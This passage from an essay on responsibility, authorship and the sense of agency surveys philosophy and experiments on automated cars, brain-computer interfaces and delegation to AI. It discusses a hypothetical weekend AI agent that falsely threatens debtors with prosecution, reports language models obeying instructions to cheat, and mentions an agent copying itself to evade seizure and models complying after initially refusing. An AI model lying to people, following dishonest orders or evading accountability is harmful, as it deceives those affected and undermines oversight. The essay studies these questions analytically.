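| Supervised | Keeping to rules under an authority who can step in | The same player with a referee watching | Yes, under its driver or its engineers |
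| Responsible | Keeping to rules, understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in response | An adult who stands her ground in an argument | No |

Nyholm compared the car to a small child. A child playing with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. But when a parent tells the child to rake leaves and makes sure it does so properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm thought automated cars and military robots are like the child with the rake, because people set their goals and watch over them. He also imagined an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult planned the robbery and is supervising it.

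Nyholm suggested identifying who is responsible for a machine's actions by asking who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who broadly understands how it works. The answer may be a driver who is ready to take over, or engineers who monitor the car and update its software. He accepted that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people completely lost control of a robot, or if one appeared on a battlefield from nowhere.

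The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agreed that such machines are supervised agents, but denied that they collaborate with us. On one leading account of acting together, two people take a walk together only if each intends that *they* take a walk. A passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about the two of them. Köhler preferred to treat machines as instruments, the way people use dogs and horses. Someone who sells police dogs must train them well and warn buyers about the risks, and a handler must keep the dog away from bystanders. If either neglects these duties and the dog bites someone, we can blame that person, but if everyone took proper care, the bite was an accident.

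Both views make humans responsible, but they differ on authorship. The adult planned the robbery, so it is the adult's own deed. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite he didn't intend, but the bite was not his act unless he set the dog on the victim. The comparison with animals fits an automated car better, because the car's passenger usually plans only a journey. If we treat the car like an animal, people can be answerable for things they did not author, which closes the responsibility gap.

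Roos de Jong raised a different difficulty. Nyholm's questions may lead to different people, since one person can stop the car, another updates its software, and a third is in the best position to watch it. The owner decides to go to the supermarket and the manufacturer decides how the car gets there, but they are hardly collaborating. De Jong was right that even after we have found everyone involved, we may not know how much blame each of them deserves. She also worried that the shares might not add up to the right total, though, as with the shop robbers, there may be no fixed total to reach. Some philosophers prefer to say that such cases have an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, since several people are fully answerable at once. That still leaves a practical problem for a victim who doesn't know whom to sue.

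### A dangerous device that behaves at random

Nyholm also tested the argument from unpredictability with the case of someone who uses a device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they can neither predict nor control it. If the device hurts someone, the user is plainly responsible. The user has no more control over it than Matthias's manufacturer has over its lifts, so lack of control cannot be enough to excuse someone.

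Nyholm concluded that only a machine with significant agency of its own could create a gap. But agency does not seem to be enough. Köhler pointed out that if a device and a dog are equally likely to hurt a bystander, it seems to make no moral difference which you use, although only the dog is an agent. You would have a better excuse if the harm came from someone who made a free and informed choice, like the man who injected himself in *Kennedy*. But that person would be responsible, so there would still be no gap.

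The test works because you know about the danger, so it does not apply in the same way to someone who buys a machine after honest and thorough tests have found it safe. It also shows only that you are responsible for taking a risk. Suppose a general sends out Sparrow's aircraft knowing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will bomb surrendering soldiers, and it does. The general may have been reckless, but he did not intend to kill them, so it would be unfair to convict him of intentional murder.

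Whether there is a responsibility gap then depends on whether the machine really has intentions. If we describe it as having them only because this helps us predict what it will do, the killing was reckless rather than murder, and the general can answer for it. If the machine really intended to kill the prisoners, there was a murder for which nobody can answer. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than Matthias thought, because it requires machines that can commit crimes but cannot be responsible for them.

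Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is a *control gap*. An autonomous machine has causal control, because its workings determine what happens. But it should imitate what philosophers call guidance control, which is the control a person has when they recognise reasons and act on them. A machine has a control gap if it falls short of this and is riskier than morality allows.

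For example, suppose a car brakes for a child in the road but does not slow down when a ball rolls out from behind a parked van. A careful driver would slow down because a child may be running after the ball. The car's control is deficient before it hits anyone, and paying compensation afterwards does not correct it. The main advantage of talking about control gaps is that we can identify them before any harm is done, whereas blame usually comes afterwards. But this doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or who authored the action. A machine without a control gap would respond to reasons about as well as a careful person, and we would still have to decide whose action it was when it braked.

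### A mirage, a legal person or a partner

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, calls the responsibility gap a mirage. The argument is about language models trained with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict these rankings as a single score, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Sarma holds that a real agent must treat some limits as non-negotiable and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. With a single score, enough points elsewhere can outweigh any limit. If being accurate earns 100 points, a system built to maximise its score will give up accuracy whenever it can earn 101 points by pleasing the user. Sarma concludes that such systems cannot respond to norms and so cannot bear responsibility, which remains entirely with the people who design, deploy and operate them.

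This argument confuses how developers train a model with how the model works afterwards. Training uses the score, but the finished model normally produces its answers without calculating it. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having many descendants, but people keep promises without considering how many descendants they will have. A model might likewise have learned to treat some limits as fixed. Sarma points out that users can often get models to comply after they refuse. This is good evidence that many of these limits are weak, but it does not rule out a trained model with firm ones.

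Even if Sarma is right about the machines, the responsibility gap remains. Sparrow and Matthias asked whether any human had enough control to be responsible, and showing that the machine is not an agent does not answer that question. Sparrow had already rejected holding the machine responsible, and Matthias never proposed blaming it. Responsibility falls on humans by default only if someone must always bear it, and nobody bore it when the vehicle was lost on Mars.

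Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would sometimes hold the machine itself to account. They ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than whether it really is a person. Their most difficult case is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Requiring every agent to have a human owner would not help here. They turn instead to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut it down. An agent could escape by copying itself under a new name, so Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to register before they can do business.

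This could get victims paid, but it would not make the agent an author. A court can arrest a ship, but the ship cannot explain what happened. Like Hobbes's bridge, it can have a representative but cannot be an author. Treating agents as legal persons could also make matters worse if companies could use agents with little money to shield themselves from claims by the people they harm.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that people and machines act jointly, which they call co-agency. They illustrate it with a composite case from child psychiatry. A boy called Noah learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and five years later he is in therapy because he cannot stop. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gently alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use a mental technique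 before the urge takes over. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises in the whole network of patient, family, therapists and technology, and that we cannot assign it to any one of them.

Noah's case counts against the idea that machines always take authorship away from people. He could no longer fully control his washing, and the wristband may help him to choose again. But needing the wristband does not make it a joint author of his choice, any more than an alarm clock is a joint author of getting up. Kropp and Renner partly accept this, noting that certain people authorise the use of AI and that the AI is never one of them. They also say that technology cannot change itself, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the wristband may learn to adjust its own thresholds.

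### An agent left alone for the weekend

Nyholm's answer relied on human supervision. He had in mind cars monitored by an attentive driver or by engineers, and robots under military command. An AI agent can now work for days without anyone watching. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent on Friday evening to collect the firm's unpaid bills, then goes away until Monday. Over the weekend the agent sends 4,000 emails, and in some of them it falsely tells customers that they are about to be prosecuted.

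The agent is still supervised by Nyholm's definition, which requires only an authority who can step in, and the owner could have logged in on Saturday. But being able to stop something is little use to a person who doesn't know it needs stopping. Matthias observed in 2004 that if every machine could have an expert watching it, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expected supervision to be difficult for weapons too. Armies may promise that a human will approve every strike, but waiting for approval is a disadvantage at the speed of modern fighting, and that speed is also what makes autonomous weapons attractive. Sarma adds that people who have to check a machine's work in a hurry end up checking only whether it looks right. The supervision premise therefore fails to describe what people actually do with agents like this one.

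Someone can still be responsible. If a father tells his small child to rake the leaves and then leaves for the weekend, they are no longer gardening together. But if the child burns down the neighbour's shed, the father has to answer for it *because* he left. The firm's owner is in a similar position, although how much we should blame him depends on what he knew. The company that built the agent may have seen it make false threats during testing, while the owner may only have read the advertisement. The company may also be the only one that can correct the agent's behaviour for all its customers, so by Nyholm's questions it is at least as strong a candidate for responsibility as the owner. If an agent's owner has died and its makers cannot be found, there is no candidate, and that is the kind of gap Nyholm conceded.

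It is harder to say who authored the threats. The owner helped cause them by starting the agent, but he did not intend them, and he lacked the knowledge of them that Aristotle would have required. Hobbes would have asked what the owner authorised, and permission to collect debts does not include permission to lie. The agent composed and sent the emails in pursuit of a goal, so it has a better claim to be their author than a hammer has to be the author of a blow. But if it cannot understand criticism or answer for what it wrote, it is at most the source of the threats, as an animal is the source of its movements. So in the Sunday night case, some people must answer for the threats, but no human is their author.

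That can change on Monday if the owner reads the emails, sees that the threats have worked and keeps the money. He has then adopted the threats as his own and can no longer say they were only the agent's doing. Hobbes's children could come to own what a guardian had done for them in much the same way.

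## Do people still feel that they act when a machine helps?

The firm's owner cannot have felt that he was sending the emails, because he was away when the agent sent them. It is harder to say what people feel when they and a machine produce a movement, a tune or a sentence together. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. It is only one of the five tests of authorship, but people naturally rely on it when they say who did something.

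### Two ways to measure a feeling

The simplest method is to ask people, after a task, how far they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Such ratings are easy to collect, but people tend to take credit for good results, and a question about control may make them think about what they ought to feel.

The other method uses an illusion. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported that people who press a key and then hear a tone judge the two events to be closer together in time than they were. The perceived gap shrinks less, or not at all, when something else moves the finger. Psychologists call this shortening *intentional binding*, and many treat it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency because the experimenter never has to mention control.

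In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) had 48 volunteers watch a clock whose hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers reported where the hand was when they pressed a switch or heard a tone. When they pressed the switch and nothing followed, they placed the press 21 milliseconds too early on average. When a tone followed 250 milliseconds later, they placed the press 15 milliseconds too late, a shift of 36 milliseconds towards the tone. They placed the tone 17 milliseconds too early when it came on its own and 102 milliseconds too early when it followed their press, a shift of 85 milliseconds towards the press. The two shifts add up to a binding score of 121 milliseconds, almost half the real gap. Other experimenters don't use a clock and instead ask people to estimate the gap, with a shorter estimate meaning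 stronger binding.

### Autopilots, music and robot arms

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods to study autopilots. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, without particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft whose heading had to change when another plane got in the way. At the lowest level of automation they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the system chose the heading, at the third it also set it, and at the highest it did everything while they watched. A message then showed whether the aircraft had avoided the other plane. Participants estimated how long the message took to appear, and after each block of trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

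With each step of automation, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell. Within individuals, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84, although each correlation rests on only four points. The three lower levels are the most useful to compare because people pressed the same button in all of them, so their feeling of having acted must have depended partly on what they did before the press, such as choosing the heading. The feeling was fairly accurate here, since someone who approves the autopilot's heading contributes less than someone who works one out.

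Something similar happens without machines. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, reports that people feel less agency when they follow an order than when they choose freely, and that people who give orders also feel less agency than when they act themselves. But an assassin and the client who hired him are both guilty, even if each feels little agency in the killing.

In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, Wenting He (2026) gave 162 Chinese university students 20 minutes each to make a 30-second piece on a "cyberpunk" theme with the help of AI. Half the students had at least six years of musical training, and half had two years or less. In one group, the AI only suggested chords or short continuations. In the second, it wrote motifs and phrases for the students to rework. In the third, it wrote the whole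 piece, and the students could make one small edit. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices' average sense of agency fell from 4.96 to 4.48 to 3.92 as the AI did more. The trained musicians' average fell further, from 5.18 to 4.63 to 3.45, perhaps because they had skills they could not use.

The limit on edits probably explains much of this drop. Students who were allowed to change only one thing were right to feel they had little control, and they might have felt differently if they had been free to rework the AI's piece. Students who reported less effort also tended to feel less agency and less ownership of the piece. But they answered all these questions after finishing, so the experiment cannot show which feeling led to which.

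With a robot arm, designers can mix the person's command and the machine's in any proportion. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used the formula

a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

where a_user is the direction in which the person pushes a joystick, a_robot is the direction of the straight line to the object, and α is the machine's share. If the object lies directly to the left and the person pushes straight ahead, an α of 0.5 sends the arm off diagonally, 45 degrees away from what the person asked for. With an α of 1 the arm heads for the object whichever way the person pushes, although in this experiment it moved only while the person was using the joystick.

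Twenty-four people used the arm to grasp a can at five settings of α, without knowing which setting was in use. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. People tended to feel more in control when the path was longer (the correlation was 0.52), but in some cases the arm took a nearly ideal path and the person's rating of agency stayed above neutral. When people could set α themselves with a dial, the average setting was close to 0.5 in just over half of the trials. But the dial started at 0.5, so they may have just left it alone. Collier and colleagues warn that disabled people, for whom such arms are meant, may experience agency differently from the people tested.

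They explain their main finding with the comparator model, in which people compare the outcome they expected from an action with what happens. The bigger the mismatch, the weaker the sense of agency. If that is right, help should weaken the feeling only when it produces an outcome people did not intend. Collier and colleagues cite experiments in which automation strengthened the sense of agency. In one of them, people credited themselves with an improvement even though they knew a computer had helped.

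*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, by the roboticists Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), also found no simple trade-off between automation and the sense of agency. Thirty healthy adults used brain signals, and at some levels eye movements, to get robots in a simulated kitchen to serve food and drink. At the lowest level of automation, they steered the robot themselves. At the highest, they picked a meal and a drink and the robot did the rest, which they found the easiest and least tiring. Their sense of agency differed only slightly between levels, and no two levels differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. The likely reason is that the brain signals were noisy, so steering the robot gave participants more decisions to make but not much more control.

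### What does binding measure?

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports a case in which binding and ratings disagree, although the autopilot experiment suggests that they measure the same thing. The study tested 46 Japanese students in pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor to one of two virtual buttons, and pressing a button produced a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In some trials a student controlled the cursor alone. In others two students shared it, so that it stayed midway between their positions and each felt a pull towards the other. In the rest a program picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand through the press.

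| Who moved the cursor | Average agency rating, from −3 to +3 | Average estimate of a 500-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 489 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 507 ms |
| Student and program | −2.24 | 491 ms |

When the program pulled their hands, almost all the students denied that they were acting, and they were largely right. Yet their average estimates of the delay, taken over all the delays, did not differ reliably from those they gave when acting alone. They should have been much longer if binding tracked the feeling of acting. Binding did follow the ratings within human pairs, where one student usually led and leaders tended to report more agency and show stronger binding than followers. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict a movement and its effects. People can easily predict the movement of their hand when a program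 pulls it steadily towards a button, even if they didn't choose the button.

The clock experiment supports them. Nagai and colleagues also bent the volunteers' fingers with an electric current, making them press the switch involuntarily. The judged time of the press still shifted by 15 milliseconds and that of the tone by 72, so almost three-quarters of the binding remained. Nagai and colleagues argue that the shift in the press separates voluntary from involuntary movements, because it was statistically significant only for the voluntary ones. But the p-values were 0.029 for voluntary movements and 0.050 for involuntary ones, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is weak evidence that the two kinds of movement differ.

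Haggard has since helped to complicate the measure. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, ran four online experiments with 26 to 30 people each. Participants played farmers who had to learn how long to wait before harvesting a crop. Each key press produced a tone, and they estimated the delay before it. Binding weakened as people settled on a waiting time, but only when the feedback was lenient enough to reward them regularly and the tone was unrelated to the harvest. When the tone arrived together with news of the harvest, binding did not fall.

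This is a problem for anyone who treats binding as a measure of felt control, because people usually report *more* control as they get better at a task. Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that binding is strongest while people are still exploring what their actions do, and weakens once they can act fluently and have nothing more to learn from the tone. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis which found that intentional action contributes to binding beyond the effect of predictability. Binding is therefore probably related to agency, but a binding score is not enough to establish whether someone felt that they acted, let alone whether they did.

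### A hand that moves early

The students whose hands the program pulled knew that they were not acting. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) looked for a way to move people's hands for them "without fully compromising the user's sense of agency". They attached electrodes that sent a current through the muscles, and asked people to tap a target on a tablet when it appeared. Such devices usually make people feel that the machine moved them. But *Demonstrating preemptive reaction* (Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes, 2019) reports that when the current came 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, people reacted 80 milliseconds faster than usual (for example, after 170 milliseconds instead of 250) and still felt that they had acted.

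The right moment for the stimulation varies from person to person. *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, a 2025 study of 13 people, calculated a "sweet spot" for each of them, ranging from −4 to 122 milliseconds. The training may also have a small lasting effect. In *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021), people who had trained with well-timed stimulation were still 8.1 milliseconds faster just after the device came off.

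The comparator model explains why people don't notice that they had help. The feeling of acting depends on a match between what a person intends and what happens, and a machine can produce that match as well as the person can. A woman who sees the target intends to tap it, expects her finger to move, and feels it move slightly sooner than it would have without help. Because the movement matches her intention, she doesn't notice that the current moved her finger before she could.

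Her feeling is therefore partly wrong. She intended the tap, but the current moved her finger before her own effort could. She also lacked control at that moment, because her finger would have tapped even if she had changed her mind. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier devices in *myo action*, asking what happens if a player decides not to hit. Their device detects what the player is trying to do from the electrical activity of his muscles, and speeds up only that movement.

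She still has some claim to the tap, because she had decided to tap whenever a target appeared, and the current carried out that decision much as a thermostat carries out a householder's. She tapped the target with help, but doing it in 170 milliseconds was not her achievement. If she beats an opponent by 50 milliseconds, she will feel that she was quick, but she will have won because of the device.

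### From brain signals to a chess move

A muscle stimulator moves a body that could have moved by itself. A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a device, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm. Tarara, Przybył and colleagues (2025), in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, describe how this works with electrodes on the scalp:

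1. The person imagines a movement, such as closing the left hand, which changes the electrical rhythms over the parts of the brain that control movement.
2. Filters remove interference from blinks, jaw movements and other sources.
3. Software reduces the remaining signal to a few informative features, such as the strength of certain rhythms.
4. A classifier, trained on examples of the person imagining each movement on cue, picks the command that fits best.

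In the kitchen experiment, each person spent ten minutes providing such examples, and the system accepted a command only after decoding it three times in a row. A decoder of this kind makes a statistical guess about which of a few commands the person is imagining, rather than reading an intention directly from the brain.

Acting with a machine's help can feel quite natural. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from the company Neuralink, plays computer chess by imagining the cursor moving. He said that this became intuitive and that "it would move where I wanted it to". Some people with Parkinson's disease have spoken much less positively about implants that stimulate the brain, with comments such as "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll." Unlike Arbaugh's implant, which takes commands from his brain, theirs change what the brain does.

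Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, uses Arbaugh's chess to ask when the output of such a device is the user's own intentional action. Philosophers have given several answers:

- Steffen Steinert and co-authors compare the cursor to a wave of the hand. We greet a friend *by* raising an arm, and Arbaugh moves the cursor *by* imagining that it moves. They are mainly interested in whether the user experiences the movement as his own action.
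- Stephen Rainey and co-authors emphasise control over how an action unfolds. A user who can start a movement but not steer it may produce something closer to an involuntary movement.
- Alfred Mele's theory of action requires an intention that correctly represents the movement, and an agent who guides the movement as it happens.
- John Searle's theory requires the intention to bring about what it aims at in the right way, and not through some accident.

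Mehta then describes a case that is a problem for the last two. Suppose Arbaugh is deciding whether to move a pawn to d3 or d4. He compares the moves by picturing each one, but picturing a move is also how he makes it. If the decoder picks up d4 and plays it while he is still thinking, Mehta calls the move voluntary but unintentional. Making the decoder respond only to stronger signals might not help, because some people imagine movements far more vividly than others, and neuroscientists have not found a signal that separates imagining a movement from intending it.

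"Voluntary" seems the wrong word for this move, because Arbaugh pictures it willingly but does not know that he is playing it. He is like Aristotle's man who fired the catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Mehta offers the case as a possibility and does not report that it has happened to anyone. Giving users a moment to reconsider would prevent most such slips. In the kitchen experiment, the chosen option turned blue before the robot acted, and the user could cancel it by clenching her jaw. A user who sees d4 light up and lets it stand has made the move on any of the four accounts.

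### Who finished the sentence?

Speech is harder to decode than chess moves, because a speaker might say almost anything. When people who can no longer speak try to talk, a speech interface records signals from their motor cortex and turns them into text or a synthetic voice. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems that produced 62 and 78 words a minute and got about one word in four wrong.

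To correct such errors, designers add a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. Suppose a patient tries to say "I'd like to stop now", and the signals fit "I'd like the soup now" equally well. If it is lunchtime and the conversation has been about food, the system may output the second sentence. It is fluent and makes sense, so her listeners have no reason to doubt that she meant it.

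Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that a user may have. *Executory control* is control over whether she speaks and roughly what she says, and *guidance control* is the ability to shape the words as they come. Most of us need guidance control in conversation because we start sentences without knowing how they will end. A language model fills in what the user had not yet decided, so even she may find it hard to tell whether the result is what she meant.

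Rainey and co-authors suggest asking whether the user sufficiently endorses the output. This fits ordinary conversation, where people often accept a word that someone else supplies. But van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that a user may also accept wording that is only close to what she meant, and may come to believe something because the device produced it. Endorsement works better as a test of answerability than of authorship, since a politician who approves his ghostwriter's draft has to answer for the book even though he didn't write it.

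To endorse a device's output, a person also needs a way to reject it. Someone who can't move or speak may have to say "that isn't what I meant" through the same decoder that got it wrong. The motor cortex is active when people hear speech as well as when they produce it, so a decoder might pick up a doctor's words and attribute them to the patient. These problems matter a great deal if doctors use the device to ask the patient whether she wants to continue treatment that keeps her alive.

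Other researchers reply that without a language model, decoding is so poor that users could express even less of what they mean. They are right that a model can increase a patient's authorship of what she says. If it helps recover the word she was trying to say, the sentence is more her own than a garbled one would be. But if the signal is too weak to favour any word and the model supplies a likely one, that word is not hers until she accepts it.

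*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) proposes a rule for how much a device may do, based on three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy means choosing the means to a given goal, as a driver-assistance system does. Strategic autonomy means choosing or ranking goals within a wider framework. Moral autonomy means recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, which Richter thinks no device can do. Under this rule, a device may take on operational and strategic work if this preserves or increases the patient's own autonomy. For strategic work, the patient must also be able to understand, challenge and interrupt what the device does.

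Richter considers an implant that treats depression by stimulating the brain when it detects certain activity. It might make a woman feel cheerful at a funeral without her understanding why. Richter also discusses a real case, a 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation made him manic, and medication could not control the mania. While the device was on, he was judged unable to give informed consent, so he could not validly agree to keep it on. Richter thinks instructions written in advance could help in such a case. But if an implant only changes someone's personality, Richter would not remove it against their present wishes, even if they had asked beforehand for its removal.

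Richter counts speech decoding as operational, arguing that the system only responds to the patient's input and does not choose the letters. That is true of a device that helps someone to spell, but a language model that decides between "stop" and "soup" does choose the word, and the two words would lead to very different results. The same device may therefore be operational in one sentence and strategic in the next, depending on how clear the signal is. When it is strategic, by Richter's own rule, the patient should be able to see the words and stop them before they are spoken. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that such checks make speech slower and less continuous. A patient chatting over lunch may prefer to risk a wrong word, but when she is deciding whether to stay on a ventilator, confirming every word is worth the delay.

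## Do people behave differently, and are they judged differently, when a machine does the work?

People who stand to gain from a machine's dishonesty may prefer not to know exactly what it will do in their name, unlike a patient who confirms each word before her device speaks. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a small financial incentive to cheat and varied how they handed the work to a machine.

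### Cheating with a dial

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each spot they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program, in one of three ways, to report for them. A second experiment, with 801 people, let those offered a program choose whether to use it, and about half did. Among those who used it, the results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

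| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Wrote down what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: accurate, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

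Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has put the lie in writing, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never mentions a false number and can tell herself that the method was up to the program.

That doesn't explain the drop from 95 to 75 percent, because a person who writes such a rule states the lie openly. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than lying ten times, or perhaps any distance from the lie makes lying easier.

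The figure of 15 percent is also hard to interpret, because only the last step of the dial counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance (about 14 percent) of choosing that step, and some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the way people gave instructions did affect how much they cheated.

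The people who turned the dial to profit still authored the false reports. They knew that the program could earn more only by reporting higher numbers than the die showed, and they could have chosen accuracy. The only thing they didn't know was which rolls it would change. They resemble Winner's officials, who arranged not to hear about misdeeds. The owner who told an AI agent to collect his bills over the weekend gave it an equally vague goal, but he had a better excuse, because an agent can collect debts without lying.

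### Are people worse with machines than with other people?

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would instruct an employee. In a third experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a die-roll task, for both a human agent and a machine. The writers said that a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that found with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

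In a fourth experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, knowing that a 35 percent tax on the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average they wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents 85.0 percent, a statistically significant but small difference. So people seem to cheat more when they delegate, and much more when the instructions can be vague, but whether the agent is a machine or a person seems to make little difference.

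Machine agents obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than human agents did. People fully obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95 percent of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

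A clerk whose employer tells him to falsify a report can refuse, and he shares the guilt if he complies. A program that carries out the same order cannot share the guilt, so someone who has a machine lie for her is at least as fully the author of the lie as someone who has a clerk do it, though she may find the order easier to give.

### When delegation makes people cooperate

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game for groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units of money and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, an average of 2 per player per round, all the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90 percent chance that they lose everything.

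Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target. So did 13 of the 15 groups in which each player picked one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and 7 of the 8 in which players set up their own programs. These samples are small, and if three more of the 15 groups had failed, they would have had the same success rate as the groups that played for themselves. Of the 16 groups that mixed people and programs, 11 reached the target, which is only a slightly higher rate than when people played for themselves.

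Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest the programs work as commitment devices. A player who sees others holding back in the fourth round may get angry or lose her nerve and stop paying, but if she chose a program at the start, she can't change her mind. They also describe an experiment by de Melo and co-authors in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a program. People behaved just as fairly when they only had to say in advance what they would do in each situation, so the benefit probably comes from deciding early and doesn't require a machine.

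The two sets of results are compatible. In the die-roll task, most people are ashamed to lie, and delegating means they don't have to tell the lie themselves. In the game, many people want to cooperate but may give up when others disappoint them, and delegating removes the chance to do so. Both effects depend on a gap between the decision and the act, but Aristotle's stone-thrower was still the author of his throw despite such a gap.

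### Credit for writing, blame for publishing

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, studied how people judge someone who uses a machine. They told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin wrote the post without AI, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

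The table gives the change in points compared with writing the post without AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

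In Singapore, a programming error left no usable comparison with unaided writing, but participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

Using a standard model thus reduced Robin's credit in every country where the comparison was made, but did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of them. The personalised model restored more than two-thirds of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States, but less than half in China. Participants who explained their ratings often said the model had drawn on Robin's own work. One wrote that the post "would not exist without Robin's initial thoughts and work".

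That is a reasonable thought, but it doesn't make Robin the writer of the new post. A batter's years of practice count towards his home run because practice changed the batter, who then had to hit the ball. Robin's earlier writing changed the model, and Robin only skimmed the result. Robin can claim the style and any ideas the model took from the old posts. If the new post contains a good argument that Robin had never thought of, the earlier posts give Robin little claim to it.

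Participants in every country assigned more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. Earp and colleagues had predicted such an asymmetry, reasoning that AI makes credit harder to earn while carelessness is still enough for blame. But participants rated credit and blame on different scales, so someone who gave 70 points of blame and 50 points of credit may not have meant that Robin deserved more blame than credit. Earp and colleagues are therefore cautious about the comparison and analysed the two separately.

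Credit and blame are also worth separating because people seem to give credit mainly for writing the post and blame mainly for publishing it. A model writes the post in the AI versions, but Robin publishes it in every version, without reading it properly. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." If people do judge the two acts separately, they aren't holding AI users to a double standard. A version in which Robin checks every claim before publishing would help to test this, since careful checking should earn some credit even when a machine wrote the text.

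The ratings also date from the summer of 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. Robin's post did not actually hurt anyone, and blame after a real accident may follow a different pattern.

### Feeling that it is yours

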